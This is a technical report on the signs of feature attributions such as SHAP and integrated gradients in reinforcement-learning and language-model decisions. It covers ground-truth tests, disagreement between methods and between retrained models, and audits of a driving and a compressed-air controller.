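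One test uses an image classifier whose weights were set by hand, so the true sign of each pixel is known. Each image has four patches of different colours on a very dark grey background. The network counts the pixels of each colour, and a softmax turns the counts into probabilities. In a simplified case with only two colours, 3 red pixels and 2 blue ones give red a probability of 0.73. Removing a blue pixel raises it to 0.88, and removing a red one lowers it to 0.50. Pixels of the winning colour therefore have a positive sign, pixels of the other patch colours have a negative sign, and background pixels have a sign of zero. These signs apply when the output being explained is the probability. If it were red's logit, which is the count of red pixels, the blue pixels would contribute nothing.

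Zhang and colleagues scored each method by its F1, which is high only if most of the attribution falls on the right pixels and most of the right pixels receive it, and set the pass mark at 0.5. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT's rules with Shapley values, passed when they ignored signs. It failed when they compared its positive values with the truly positive pixels, and also when they compared its negative values with the truly negative ones. It often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of the same colour.

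This 2023 result is for a classifier, and it may make DeepSHAP look worse than it is. The test used a black baseline, although the true background was dark grey. Zhang and colleagues built the network to respond erratically to any colour outside its design, including black, to imitate trained networks given unfamiliar inputs. Integrated gradients failed with the black baseline and passed with the true background colour, and the choice of baseline mattered in the same way for occlusion. The test therefore doesn't show whether the fault is in DeepSHAP or in the baseline used with it.

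Explaining the winner's probability also made the signs harder to recover. Because the logits are pixel counts, a colour that trails the leader by 10 pixels has about 1/22,000 of the leader's probability. Removing one of the trailing colour's pixels hardly changes the winner's probability, so a small numerical error could reverse the sign. The same removal would have changed the margin between the two colours' logits by a full point.

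A failed test shows that a method, with those settings, can't be trusted on every network of this type. Passing is much weaker evidence, since the method might still fail on another network. Engineers can still check their own attribution code by running it on a hand-written policy whose contributions they already know, such as the earlier one with the lane signal. With both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, Shapley code should return +0.5 for closing speed and +1.5 for the lane signal. A different sign would point to a bug, a wrong baseline or too few samples.

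Zhang and colleagues also used their network to check three popular scores that don't need a known formula. *Insertion* adds pixels to a blank image in order of their attribution and measures how fast the output rises. *Deletion* removes them in that order and measures how fast it falls. *Sensitivity-N* changes random sets of pixels and correlates the change in output with the total attribution of each set. Each score ranked eight attribution methods, and Zhang and colleagues compared that ranking with the one based on the known formula. A correlation of 1 means the same order:

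| Score | Network erratic on unfamiliar colours | Network steady on unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

All three scores became less reliable when changing a pixel could create a colour that was new to the network. The comparison is rough, because it covers only eight methods and, according to the paper's appendix, the two columns use different versions of the known answer. But the risk applies directly to policies, since masking their inputs can also create states that never occur.

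### Whether the sign predicts a real change

A contribution's size and sign may not be equally accurate, so they need separate tests. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) ran both tests on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as 32,768 features, most of them zero at any moment. They trained a classifier, or *probe*, to tell positive film reviews from negative using these features, and computed SHAP values for its output.

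To measure real effects, they changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful". They did this for 116 features. The table gives rank correlations between each attribution score and the measured effects, where 0 means no relation:

| Attribution score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
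|---|---|---|
| SHAP averaged over sentences, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP averaged over sentences, neural probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP for each sentence, linear probe | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| SHAP for each sentence, neural probe | 0.08 | 0.09 |

They raised each feature to test the averaged scores and the weights. For single sentences, they switched features off, and the figures here cover only features that were active in the sentence.

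The averaged SHAP values gave some indication of how much a feature mattered but did not reliably indicate its direction. This counts less against SHAP than it seems to, because the averaging explains the unreliable signs. For the linear probe, the averaged value is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's mean over 2,000 test sentences and its mean over 100 background sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is mostly sampling noise and its sign is nearly random. The same effect makes a policy's contributions average to zero over the states it visits. The probe's weights indicated direction better because they are slopes, which measure how the output changes when a feature is raised.

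The single-sentence rows are the fairer test, and the direction was only weakly right in them. Part of the reason may be that the SHAP values explain the probe, while the measured effects are on GPT-2's own output. A feature can help the probe recognise a positive review without making GPT-2 more likely to write "wonderful". A test on a policy can avoid this mismatch by attributing the braking score and then measuring the change in that same score. The low correlations therefore don't carry over to policies, but the practice of scoring direction separately and the warning against averaging signed values before testing them still apply.

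The results were also fragile. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the averaged test with ten random samples of 20 features each, none of the 150 individual correlations stayed significant after correction for the number of tests.

In a further experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that the cause of the change was certain. They either added a short clause with a sentiment word or deleted the only sentiment word, then tested whether SHAP identified the features whose activity had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for deletions. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. A simpler reason may be that a feature that is usually zero and has just become zero is close to its baseline, so its contribution is small. The same would happen in a driving policy when an obstacle disappears from a lane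 that is usually clear. SHAP would give the clear lane almost no credit for the decision to stop braking.

*Infidelity* is a standard score that also compares attributions with real changes. Sarpong and Commey, who include it among the measures a study could report, define it as the average of

[I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²,

where I is a random change to the inputs and I · φ multiplies each input's change by its attribution and adds up the results. For a linear policy, the only attributions that always score a perfect zero are the coefficients. So infidelity tests slopes. In the linear braking policy with the gap's baseline at 1, the gap's correct contribution is +0.5 and its coefficient is −1, and infidelity would penalise the correct contribution for having the wrong sign. Anyone who uses this score to check contributions should first convert them to changes per unit of input, and even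 then the match is exact only for linear policies.

### Claims about Atari agents

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested explanations of reinforcement-learning agents by changing the game. They first surveyed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to make claims about an agent, 46 claims in all. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with further experimental evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps. Some claims were impossible to test, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

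"Exploratory Not Explanatory: Counterfactual Analysis of Saliency Maps for Deep Reinforcement Learning" recommends stating which objects the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should follow, so that the claim can be proved wrong. The paper tests such predictions in Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object. The game draws the screen itself, so the agent sees a picture the game could have produced rather than one with a blurred or blacked-out patch.

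Atrey and colleagues tested a popular claim about Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The claim is that agents learn to open a tunnel through the wall and aim at it, and the map for the agent they tested did highlight the tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when they moved the bricks sideways. But the highlight grew weaker when they moved the bricks left and stronger when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks didn't restore the original pattern.

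In Amidar, a maze game with enemies to avoid, the maps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, often because the agent died early, but the highlight on the score stayed much the same. Changes in the highlight correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27), and only one of the correlations was statistically significant. The agent depended on the score, but the brightness of the highlight didn't show how much.

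The maps also seemed to highlight enemies more when they came close, but over 1,000 frames of ordinary play this held for only one of the five enemies. The correlation between that enemy's distance and its brightness was −0.28. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemy nearer and farther themselves, the correlation was −0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Something else that varied with distance during play probably produced the pattern.

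These experiments tested one agent per game and measured how strongly inputs were highlighted, but not whether those inputs supported or opposed the action. They also assume that an agent that understands tunnels must respond equally strongly to every tunnel. That may be too strict, because a skilled player might care more about a tunnel that the ball is about to reach. A signed claim allows a more direct test that doesn't require interpreting the brightness of a map. If an enemy on the right supports going left, moving the enemy away should reduce the margin of left over right.

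### When methods disagree

When users have no known formula or simulator to check against, they often compare several attribution methods and trust the results the methods share. Krishna and colleagues found that methods can agree on very little, and in 2022 they named this the *disagreement problem*. According to Sarpong and Commey, the study compared six methods on four tasks, and the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The models were trained by supervised learning on labelled examples.

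Sarpong and Commey answer that most such disagreements mean nothing, because the methods were computing different quantities, such as a slope and a contribution. They also cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which integrated gradients from a zero baseline and from an average baseline could disagree about the sign of most inputs to the same prediction. Before reporting a disagreement, they would have a researcher

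1. check that both methods explain the same output and divide it among the same inputs,
2. compare the baselines and the rules for removing inputs,
3. measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget,
4. and call the disagreement real only if all of these match.

This order avoids a lot of wasted argument, but it doesn't always lead to one right answer. In the earlier example, min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1 × x₂, integrated gradients gave the second input −0.3 and the Shapley value gave it +0.2, with the same output, the same baseline and no approximation error. The signs differ because the methods divide credit for an interaction differently. Sarpong and Commey would also require the methods to share a path, which excludes this case, but two methods that share everything on their list are nearly the same method.

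Agreement between attribution methods is also weak evidence that a sign is correct. On Xie and Al-Moubayed's neural probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient times input agreed fairly well about the sizes of contributions, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but all three matched the measured effects much less well. On the linear probe they agreed perfectly because their formulas reduce to the same expression. Methods that share an unsuitable baseline may also all give the same misleading sign.

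### When equally good models disagree

Retraining can change a sign even if the attribution method stays fixed. In *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) used supervised models to predict whether children would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. They trained a set of boosted decision trees and a neural network five times each, applied SHAP to both, and compared the signs for the same patient. Sign agreement was 0.97 for the leading input, 0.75 for the top five and 0.41 over all inputs.

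The figure for the leading input makes the method look better than it is. Brankovic and colleagues analysed only patients whose readmission the models had predicted correctly, and the largest contribution to a prediction of readmission will usually be positive, as will the largest contribution to a policy's chosen action. Inputs that oppose an action tend to rank lower, where the two models agreed least.

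An agreement of 0.41 is also lower than the 0.5 expected from coin flips. Zeros may explain this. A tree model gives exactly zero to any input it never uses, while a neural network gives almost every input some small positive or negative value. A study that reports sign agreement should specify how it counts zeros, or leave out contributions too small to matter.

*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) proposes a stricter way to use several models. It accepts a statement about attributions only if the statement holds for every model in the *Rashomon set*, which contains all models of a given type whose average error on the data is at most a chosen limit ε. Under the resulting *sign consensus*, an input has a positive sign if its contribution is positive in every model in the set, a negative sign if its contribution is negative in every model, and no agreed sign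 otherwise.

Their example shows what this adds to an average. They generated data from a formula with four inputs, the last of which has no effect, and trained five neural networks. All five predicted well, with typical errors of 0.47 to 0.62 on an outcome whose standard deviation was 4.91. At one point, the SHAP values were:

| Input | Average contribution | Variance across the five networks |
|---|---|---|
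| x₁ | 3.90 | 0.34 |
| x₂ | 4.65 | 0.46 |
| x₃ | 2.23 | 0.10 |
| x₄ | −0.15 | 0.12 |

Among five numbers, none can lie more than two standard deviations from the average, so the contributions of x₁, x₂ and x₃ must be positive in all five networks. The contributions of x₄ average −0.15 and have a variance of 0.12. That variance is too large for five numbers with that average if none is positive, so at least one network gave x₄ a positive contribution. Because x₄ does nothing, the consensus rule's result of no sign is better than the average, which implies that x₄ slightly lowers the prediction.

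Laberge and colleagues point out that five networks are only a small sample of the models that fit the data, and a sixth might disagree where those five agree. They can search the whole set of well-fitting models when the models are of some simpler kinds, including linear models and random forests, but not when they are neural networks. For policies, the natural substitute is to train several from different random seeds and keep those whose return is within a stated distance of the best. The comparison must use the same state, named action and replacement values for every policy, because each policy visits different states and may choose a different action.

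Consensus among policies is suited to testing claims about the task, such as "a short gap is a reason to brake". It is the wrong test for an accident investigator, who needs to know why the policy in a particular car braked. The sign assigned to the gap for that policy could be correct even if four other policies would have used the gap differently.

### What exact contributions leave open

Even when a contribution is free of error and every method agrees on it, a user may not be able to infer from it what would happen if the input changed. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a precise version of this for methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients, in the impossibility theorem described near the start of the report.

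The earlier pair of policies, one linear and one curved, showed the problem for a single baseline of zero. Averaging over many baselines doesn't remove it. Let a braking score be g(closing speed) − gap, where g is some function. Any method that the theorem covers must give closing speed the contribution

g(current speed) − average of g over the baseline speeds.

Only the value of g now and its average enter this formula, so g can do anything else between those speeds. Suppose that speeds of 0, 1, 2 and 3 occur equally often and that these four speeds form the baseline. Two policies have the following values of g, joined by straight lines, which an ordinary ReLU network can reproduce exactly:

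| Closing speed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g in policy A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| g in policy B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

When closing speed is 2, it contributes 2 − 1.5 = +0.5 in both policies, and the gap's contribution is also the same in both. But if closing speed rises to 3, the braking score goes up by 1 in policy A and down by 1 in policy B.

A user who sees only the contributions has to guess which policy is in the car. Suppose the user answers "the score will rise" with probability p. The user is right with probability p for policy A and 1 − p for policy B, so no rule for reading the contributions can guarantee being right more than half the time on both. More samples don't help, because the contributions are already exact.

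Sarpong and Commey cite the theorem as proof that attribution methods must disagree. In the example, marginal Shapley values and expected gradients agree perfectly about both policies, yet neither shows which way the score will move, so disagreement between methods is not the difficulty.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise querying the policy directly. Here, running it at speeds of 2 and 3 distinguishes A from B in two passes through the network.

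### Testing one sign in one state

The same approach can test a single signed contribution. Suppose that an attribution chart shows a short gap supporting a car's decision to brake. An engineer could test the claim as follows:

1. Write down the state, the output and the comparison. Here, the claim could be that the current gap raises the margin of braking over coasting, compared with other gaps that occur at a similar closing speed.
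2. Choose replacement gaps that could really occur. In a simulator, move the vehicle ahead and let the simulator recompute every sensor reading that depends on its position. With recorded data only, borrow gaps from similar visited states.
3. Run the policy on the original state and on the changed one, and subtract the changed margin from the original. A positive difference means that the current gap supported braking.
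4. Repeat this with many replacement gaps and with different random seeds for drawing them. Report the average difference, its confidence interval and the share of differences that were positive.
5. Repeat the test with other inputs changed too, especially any that interact with the gap or carry the same information.

Suppose that 40 replacement gaps give an average difference of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 1.2, and that 10 of the 40 differences are negative. The 95% interval for the average runs from about 0.4 to 1.2, so the short gap supports braking on average. But a chart that shows only a plus sign would hide the negative differences.

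The change made in a test has to match the claim being tested. Changing the gap and letting the simulator adjust the other readings tests the gap's causal contribution. Changing the gap reading alone tests how the policy uses that number, as marginal removal does. If the claim is that a slightly larger gap would make braking less likely, the right test is to increase the gap slightly.

A mismatch doesn't prove that a Shapley value is wrong. In the policy with the lane signal, closing speed has opposite effects with and without an obstacle, so a test in only one situation would miss the interaction. Step 5 should change duplicate inputs, such as the earlier radar and camera, together.

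To make a claim about the task and not just one controller, the engineer would also repeat the test on policies trained from different seeds. Five policies are enough to expose an unstable sign, but agreement among all five would not establish that the sign is stable, because five coin flips all match one time in 16.

Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes to the game work poorly on agents with memory, because each change can affect what the agent remembers later. An engineer can avoid this build-up by running the original and changed inputs from the same stored memory and comparing a single decision, although that memory still holds traces of the original input. If the car has been tracking a short gap for two seconds, changing only the latest reading may leave the margin almost unchanged. To test the gap's full influence, the engineer has to change the earlier readings too and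 rerun the policy from the first changed reading.

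## Use in explaining and auditing controllers

Engineers usually know roughly how a controller should react to each of its inputs. For example, a car should accelerate less as it nears the speed limit, and a compressor should work less when the tank is full. An engineer can check the sign of each input's contribution against these expectations before the controller goes into service.

### A car that obeys speed limits

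Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, applied signed feature attribution to a policy driving a simulated car on a single-lane road. The policy has seven inputs: the car's speed, its acceleration one step earlier, the current speed limit, the next two limits and the distances to them. The explained output is the action, a number from −1 (hardest braking) to +1 (full acceleration). A positive contribution therefore means more acceleration, even when the car is braking. They used a version of SHAP built on DeepLIFT, with a baseline action of 0.08.

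At 270 metres, shortly after the speed limit had risen to 33.3 metres per second, the car accelerated fully. The current limit contributed +1.45. The action was only 0.92 above the baseline, so the other six inputs together must have contributed about −0.53.

Over the whole route, low speeds contributed positively and high speeds negatively. The distance to the next speed limit contributed negatively when a lower limit was close. The previous acceleration contributed positively if the car was already accelerating. Liessner and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which penalises abrupt changes in acceleration. They write that accelerating harder at very high speeds would be a strong sign of misbehaviour, and they did not find this.

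The two inputs describing the second upcoming speed limit contributed almost nothing, and Liessner and colleagues infer that they matter less to the agent. The test drive gives no evidence of this for the distance input. The car detects limits up to 150 metres ahead, and the route never had two changes of limit within that range, so the distance to the second limit stayed at 150 metres throughout. Liessner and colleagues computed the contributions from the states of this drive, so the contribution of this constant input had to be zero. A route with two changes of limit less than 150 metres apart would show whether the distance matters to the agent.

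Beechey and colleagues wrote in 2023 that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning were "incorrect or incomplete". Their objection to averaging the numbers that label discrete actions doesn't apply to this car, because its action is continuous. Their objection to treating inputs as independent is more relevant, because speed and speed limit normally rise together. Replacing one without the other can produce inputs that describe a car travelling at motorway speed in a slow zone.

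Liessner and colleagues mention that when Rizzo and colleagues applied SHAP to a traffic-signal controller in 2019, unintuitive explanations and overfitting remained problems.

### Compressed air for a factory

In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), Bezold, Wagner and colleagues trained a controller for a tool factory's compressed-air system. Two variable-speed compressors and one fixed-speed compressor, which is either on or off, supply a shared tank. The policy receives the tank pressure, a forecast of air demand for the next one, three or five 5-second steps, and the current level of each compressor. It outputs a setpoint for each compressor.

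The explained output was the sum of the setpoints, and the baseline was the average over 1,024 random states. Explaining the sum can show why the controller produces more or less air in total. It can't show why the controller assigns more air to one compressor than to another, because an input that raises one setpoint and lowers another by the same amount contributes zero to the sum. Explaining each setpoint separately would show this without more runs of the policy, since the sum is calculated from the individual setpoints.

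Bezold and colleagues analysed the contributions at three levels.

The first is the average size of each input's contribution over 120 random states. Pressure had the largest average in every configuration, usually followed by the forecast for the next step. These averages don't show whether an input raised or lowered the controller's output. The paper nevertheless describes a value of 0.374 for pressure, apparently one of these averages, as an increase of 0.374 in the output.

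The second level plots each contribution against the value of its input. Low pressure contributed positively and high pressure negatively. The forecast had the opposite pattern, and both plots were nearly straight lines. Contributions from the compressor levels were smaller and noisier. Unexpectedly, the fixed-speed compressor's level tended to contribute negatively when the compressor was off, so being off was associated with a lower total setpoint.

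The third level explains single decisions. Bezold and colleagues built nine states by combining minimum, nominal and maximum pressure with forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% of demand. Minimum pressure and a forecast of full demand each pushed the output up, while maximum pressure and a forecast of no demand each pushed it down.

They also checked the forecast's effect without attribution, by raising the forecast gradually while holding the pressure at each of five values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar. At the lower pressures, the controller responded to higher forecasts with more output, which agrees with the attribution signs. But three of the five pressures are above the system's limit of 8 bar, so part of this test covers states the controller should rarely reach.

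In another check, the pressure varied in a wave while demand stayed constant, and the pressure's contribution remained positive throughout. This is harder to reconcile with the other results, because it agrees with the second-level plots only if the pressure never rose above its baseline average during the wave.

On one representative day of factory data, the learned controller used about 4% less energy than the installed one, mainly by keeping the pressure lower. The attribution signs suggest that it did this sensibly, but they are weak evidence of safety. A controller that increased its output only slightly at minimum pressure would have the same positive sign and could still let the pressure fall too far.

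Bezold and colleagues also explained a version of the controller after only five training iterations. The level of one compressor had the largest average contribution, ahead of pressure and forecast. The researchers conclude that attributions are meaningful only for a policy that has learned plausible control logic. That conclusion is mostly wrong for auditing, because the contributions describe what the network computes however well it performs, and an audit should report a strange ranking in a bad controller as a warning.

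### Reading a simpler copy of the policy

Another option is to train a simple model to imitate the policy and then read the simple model. Saulières counts 34 works that do this, 17 of them with decision trees. ReShap, from Qian and colleagues, combines such a copy, called a *surrogate*, with SHAP:

1. Run the trained policy for 1,000 episodes and record every visited state with the action taken.
2. For Atari games, use a convolutional network to compress four successive frames of 84 by 84 pixels into 16 numbers, called features.
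3. Compute the SHAP value of each feature in each state.
4. Fit a decision tree, a logistic regression and a linear regression that predict the action from the features.
5. Measure each surrogate's *fidelity*, the share of states in which it picks the policy's action, and its return when it plays the game itself.

Step 3 has no effect on step 4. Qian and colleagues state that the SHAP values aren't used to select the training states, and the surrogates learn only from the features and actions. Leaving out SHAP would produce the same trees, so the trees' performance is not evidence that the SHAP values are right.

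SILVER, the method that ReShap extends, uses SHAP values to choose its training data. Li, Siddique and Cao introduced it in 2025. According to *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025), SILVER treats each state's SHAP values as the coordinates of a point and groups the points into one cluster per action. It then finds points about equally far from two cluster centres, takes these to be states where the policy does not clearly favour either action, and fits a linear regression to them.

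This was designed for tasks with two actions and a few named inputs, such as balancing a pole on a cart. With more actions, a point can lie near several clusters at once, so its position no longer shows which action the policy would take. Qian and Zhao therefore kept SILVER's points but queried the policy for its action at each one. They had one point for every pair of actions, which gave 36 points for the 9 actions of Ms. Pacman and 153 for the 18 actions of RoadRunner. ReShap drops these boundary points and trains on all visited states. One leaf of its Ms. Pacman tree covers 76,141 of those states.

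Comparing the signs of coefficients between controllers can mislead if a positive score stands for different actions. For pole balancing, Qian and colleagues print the linear formulas that SILVER and ReShap produced for three training algorithms. All 12 input coefficients are negative in SILVER's formulas and positive in ReShap's, yet the two sets of controllers performed about equally well. The likely reason is that a positive score means "push right" in one set and "push left" in the other. Someone who didn't know this would conclude from the coefficients that the two methods disagree about every input.

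ReShap's surrogates varied widely in how much of the original policy's return they earned:

| Game and training algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman, PPO | About 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pacman, DQN | About 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | About 0% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | About 0% |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
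| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

The table leaves out the two Atari policies that always took the same action, since any surrogate can copy those perfectly.

A surrogate can earn a high return and still explain the policy poorly. In the last row, logistic regression earned almost twice the return of the policy it was copying but chose the same action in only 73.0% of states. The tree agreed with the policy in 78.0% of states but earned less than half the policy's return. Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary, which makes sense for choosing a replacement controller. An auditor of the original policy needs to put fidelity first, because a surrogate that earns a higher return must be acting differently from the policy.

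### What named inputs add

Lunar Lander's eight inputs are physical quantities, such as height and vertical speed, so a reader can make sense of a surrogate's formulas. In one state that Qian and colleagues work through, the logistic regression copied from the PPO policy fires the left engine, with a logit about 0.3 above that of the main engine. Their coefficients are enough to divide this margin, using zero as the baseline for every input:

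| Part of the margin of left engine over main engine | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Margin with all inputs at zero | +3.7 |
| Height of 0.63 | +10.7 |
| Vertical speed of −0.205 (falling) | −15.7 |
| All other inputs | +1.6 |

The lander's height supports using the left engine first, while its fall supports braking with the main engine instead. The two effects are large and almost cancel, so the decision was close. Like the formulas, these contributions describe the surrogate, so they explain the original policy only as far as the surrogate copies it.

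The 16 features that ReShap extracts from Atari screens have no given meaning. In one Ms. Pacman state, the tree chooses action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. Qian and colleagues had a language model turn this into prose, but the result mostly repeats that certain features are above or below their thresholds. The printed trees also show only the first three levels of the full trees used in the performance tests.

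In a user study, 50 participants answered four questions about the Ms. Pacman tree for the PPO policy. For each question, they worked out which action the tree would choose given a list of feature values. They then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. No one did the task without a tree, and no one did it with SHAP values, so the study can't show whether trees or SHAP values helped people understand the policy.

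The study also seems to have used a different tree from the one in the paper. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands, but the printed tree first tests feature 13. The values fit the tree in Qian and Zhao's earlier paper, which tests feature 12 against about 14,173, then feature 4 against about 2,305 and feature 2 against about 6,695. In the second question, features 12, 4 and 2 are about 6,893, 765 and 6,188, all below their thresholds, so the earlier tree would choose action 7. Participants could answer correctly by comparing three pairs of numbers, without knowing anything about Ms. Pacman.

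### Tool calls by language models

A language model agent also chooses between actions, such as answering in text or calling a tool like web search. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this choice mainly in Qwen3-8B. This model begins every tool call with the same special marker, so the marker's logit is a suitable output to explain.

Gong and colleagues wrote 500 pairs of coding prompts that differed only in a single verb, such as "write" versus "discuss". On the pairs held out for testing, the marker's average logit was 32.28 with verbs that ask for action and 25.11 with verbs that ask for analysis. An action verb therefore contributed about +7.2 relative to an analysis verb. They kept only pairs in which the verb changed the decision, so this figure overstates how much a verb usually matters.

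The figures also show how the baseline affects the interpretation:

| Baseline | Effect of an action verb | Effect of an analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
| Task text alone, with calls in 32.3% of cases | +67.7 percentage points | −32.3 percentage points |
| Neutral request, with an average call probability of 0.85 | At most +0.15 | −0.84 |

If the baseline is the task text alone, "write" seems to trigger the tool call, but if the baseline is a neutral request, "discuss" seems to prevent a call the model would otherwise have made. Gong and colleagues favour the second reading. They traced the model's strong tendency to call tools to the part of the prompt that shows how to format a call. Without this template the model hardly ever called a tool, and with the template alone it almost always did, whichever type of verb the request used. The tool descriptions made the model more sensitive to the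 verb.

The study then tested this result by calculating, from the prompt pairs, the average difference that the verb made to the model's internal activity at one layer, and changing the activity by that amount. Adding the difference on analysis prompts made the model call a tool every time, and subtracting it on action prompts stopped every call. In longer telecom-support conversations with 16 to 43 available tools, subtracting it stopped 36.7% of calls, and adding it caused calls on 70.0% of the turns that would have been text. Random changes of the same size affected 1.5% and 0% of turns, respectively. The effect therefore extends beyond the coding prompts, though it is weaker in the telecom conversations. The experiments examined whether the model calls a tool and do not explain why it picks one tool over another.

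### How to audit the signs

The two controller studies compared signs with expectations after seeing the results. This makes it easy to find a reason for whatever sign appears. A stricter audit fixes the expectations first:

1. Choose the explained output, the baseline and the rule for removing inputs. Then have someone who knows the plant or vehicle write down the expected sign of each input, with its conditions and a reason. For the air controller, one entry could be "pressure below target raises total output, because the tank needs refilling".
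2. Choose the states. Draw some from logs of normal operation and build others to cover dangerous situations, and report the two groups separately.
3. Compute the contributions with confidence intervals. List every state in which an input has the unexpected sign, its interval excludes zero and the contribution is large enough to matter.
4. Recompute the listed contributions with fresh random samples and drop those that don't recur.
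5. Test the remaining violations by changing the input and running the policy, as described in the previous section.
6. Decide what caused each violation. If the policy is at fault, retrain it and repeat the audit with the same list of expectations.

Step 4 reduces the false alarms that a large audit will produce. Suppose an input has no effect in any of 2,000 states. With 95% intervals, sampling error alone would make its contribution look clearly negative in about 50 of them. After one repetition with fresh samples, only about one of the 50 would remain.

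An audit also needs enough states to catch rare faults. If a fault appears in one visited state in 1,000, a random sample of 500 visited states has a 61% chance of missing it. A sample of about 3,000 has a 95% chance of including it at least once.

A violation that survives step 4 can have several causes:

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the policy | A realistic change to the input moves the output the wrong way, and the controller does worse | A cart near the left edge of its track keeps pushing left |
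| Correlated input | The sign is unexpected under conditional removal but not under marginal removal | A wide gap "supports" braking because it usually comes with a high closing speed |
| Wrong expectation | The intervention confirms the sign, and the controller performs well | Earlier acceleration supports further acceleration because the reward penalises jerks |
| Artefact of the method | The sign changes with the baseline or with more samples | An outdoor temperature supports heating in Celsius and opposes it in Fahrenheit |

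The fixed-speed air compressor's level contributed negatively when the compressor was off. Bezold and colleagues call this counterintuitive, perhaps because one would expect the other compressors to make up for it. They suggest that when demand is low, even this compressor's minimum output would be too much. Alternatively, because the reward penalises switching the compressor on and off too often, the policy may have learned to leave it off once it is off, much as the car learned to avoid abrupt changes in acceleration.

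To test the two explanations, an engineer could take states in which the compressor is off, change its recorded status to on, keep the pressure and forecast the same, and compare all three setpoints. If the policy avoids switching, the compressor's own setpoint should rise, even when demand is high. If low demand is the reason, the effect should appear only in states with low demand. The setpoints need to be compared separately because their sum could hide the difference.

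Neither controller study found a fault, so it is unclear how well such an audit would detect one. An engineer could test this by training a second controller with a planted fault, such as reversing the sign of its pressure reading in a tenth of its training episodes, and asking a colleague who doesn't know about the change to audit it. If the colleague misses the fault, a clean audit of the real controller is only weak evidence that it has no faults.

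### What an audit can miss

An audit based on logs misses situations that have not happened yet. The car's test route, for example, had no closely spaced speed limits. Randomly generated states can fill such gaps but may combine readings that never occur together. Liessner and colleagues avoided random inputs for this reason. Bezold and colleagues used them, so their plots may include reactions the controller would never show in the factory.

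The first step fails if the inputs have no meaning to people, since nobody can say in advance whether feature 13 of an Atari network ought to support going left. The auditor can instead analyze things people can name, for example by removing whole objects from the screen. Otherwise the audit can check only whether the signs are stable, and a policy with consistent flaws would pass that check.

Memory causes a different problem. The air controller's network contains an LSTM, which carries information forward from earlier steps, although the paper describes the policy as depending only on the current state. The latest pressure reading may therefore get only a small contribution, as with the car that has been tracking a short gap. Treating the memory as an input would show how much it contributes, and attributing the decision to the readings of the past minute would show which of them mattered.

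Finally, readers can mistake a contribution for the cause of an event. Suppose the air controller suddenly runs all three compressors at full power, and the chart shows a large positive contribution from a low pressure reading. This explains the controller's response and has the sign an engineer would expect, but it doesn't explain why the reading is low. A pipe may have burst, or a faulty sensor may be misreporting normal pressure. The policy receives only the reading, so the contributions would be identical in both cases, and an investigator would have to inspect the pipe and the sensor to find out which had failed.
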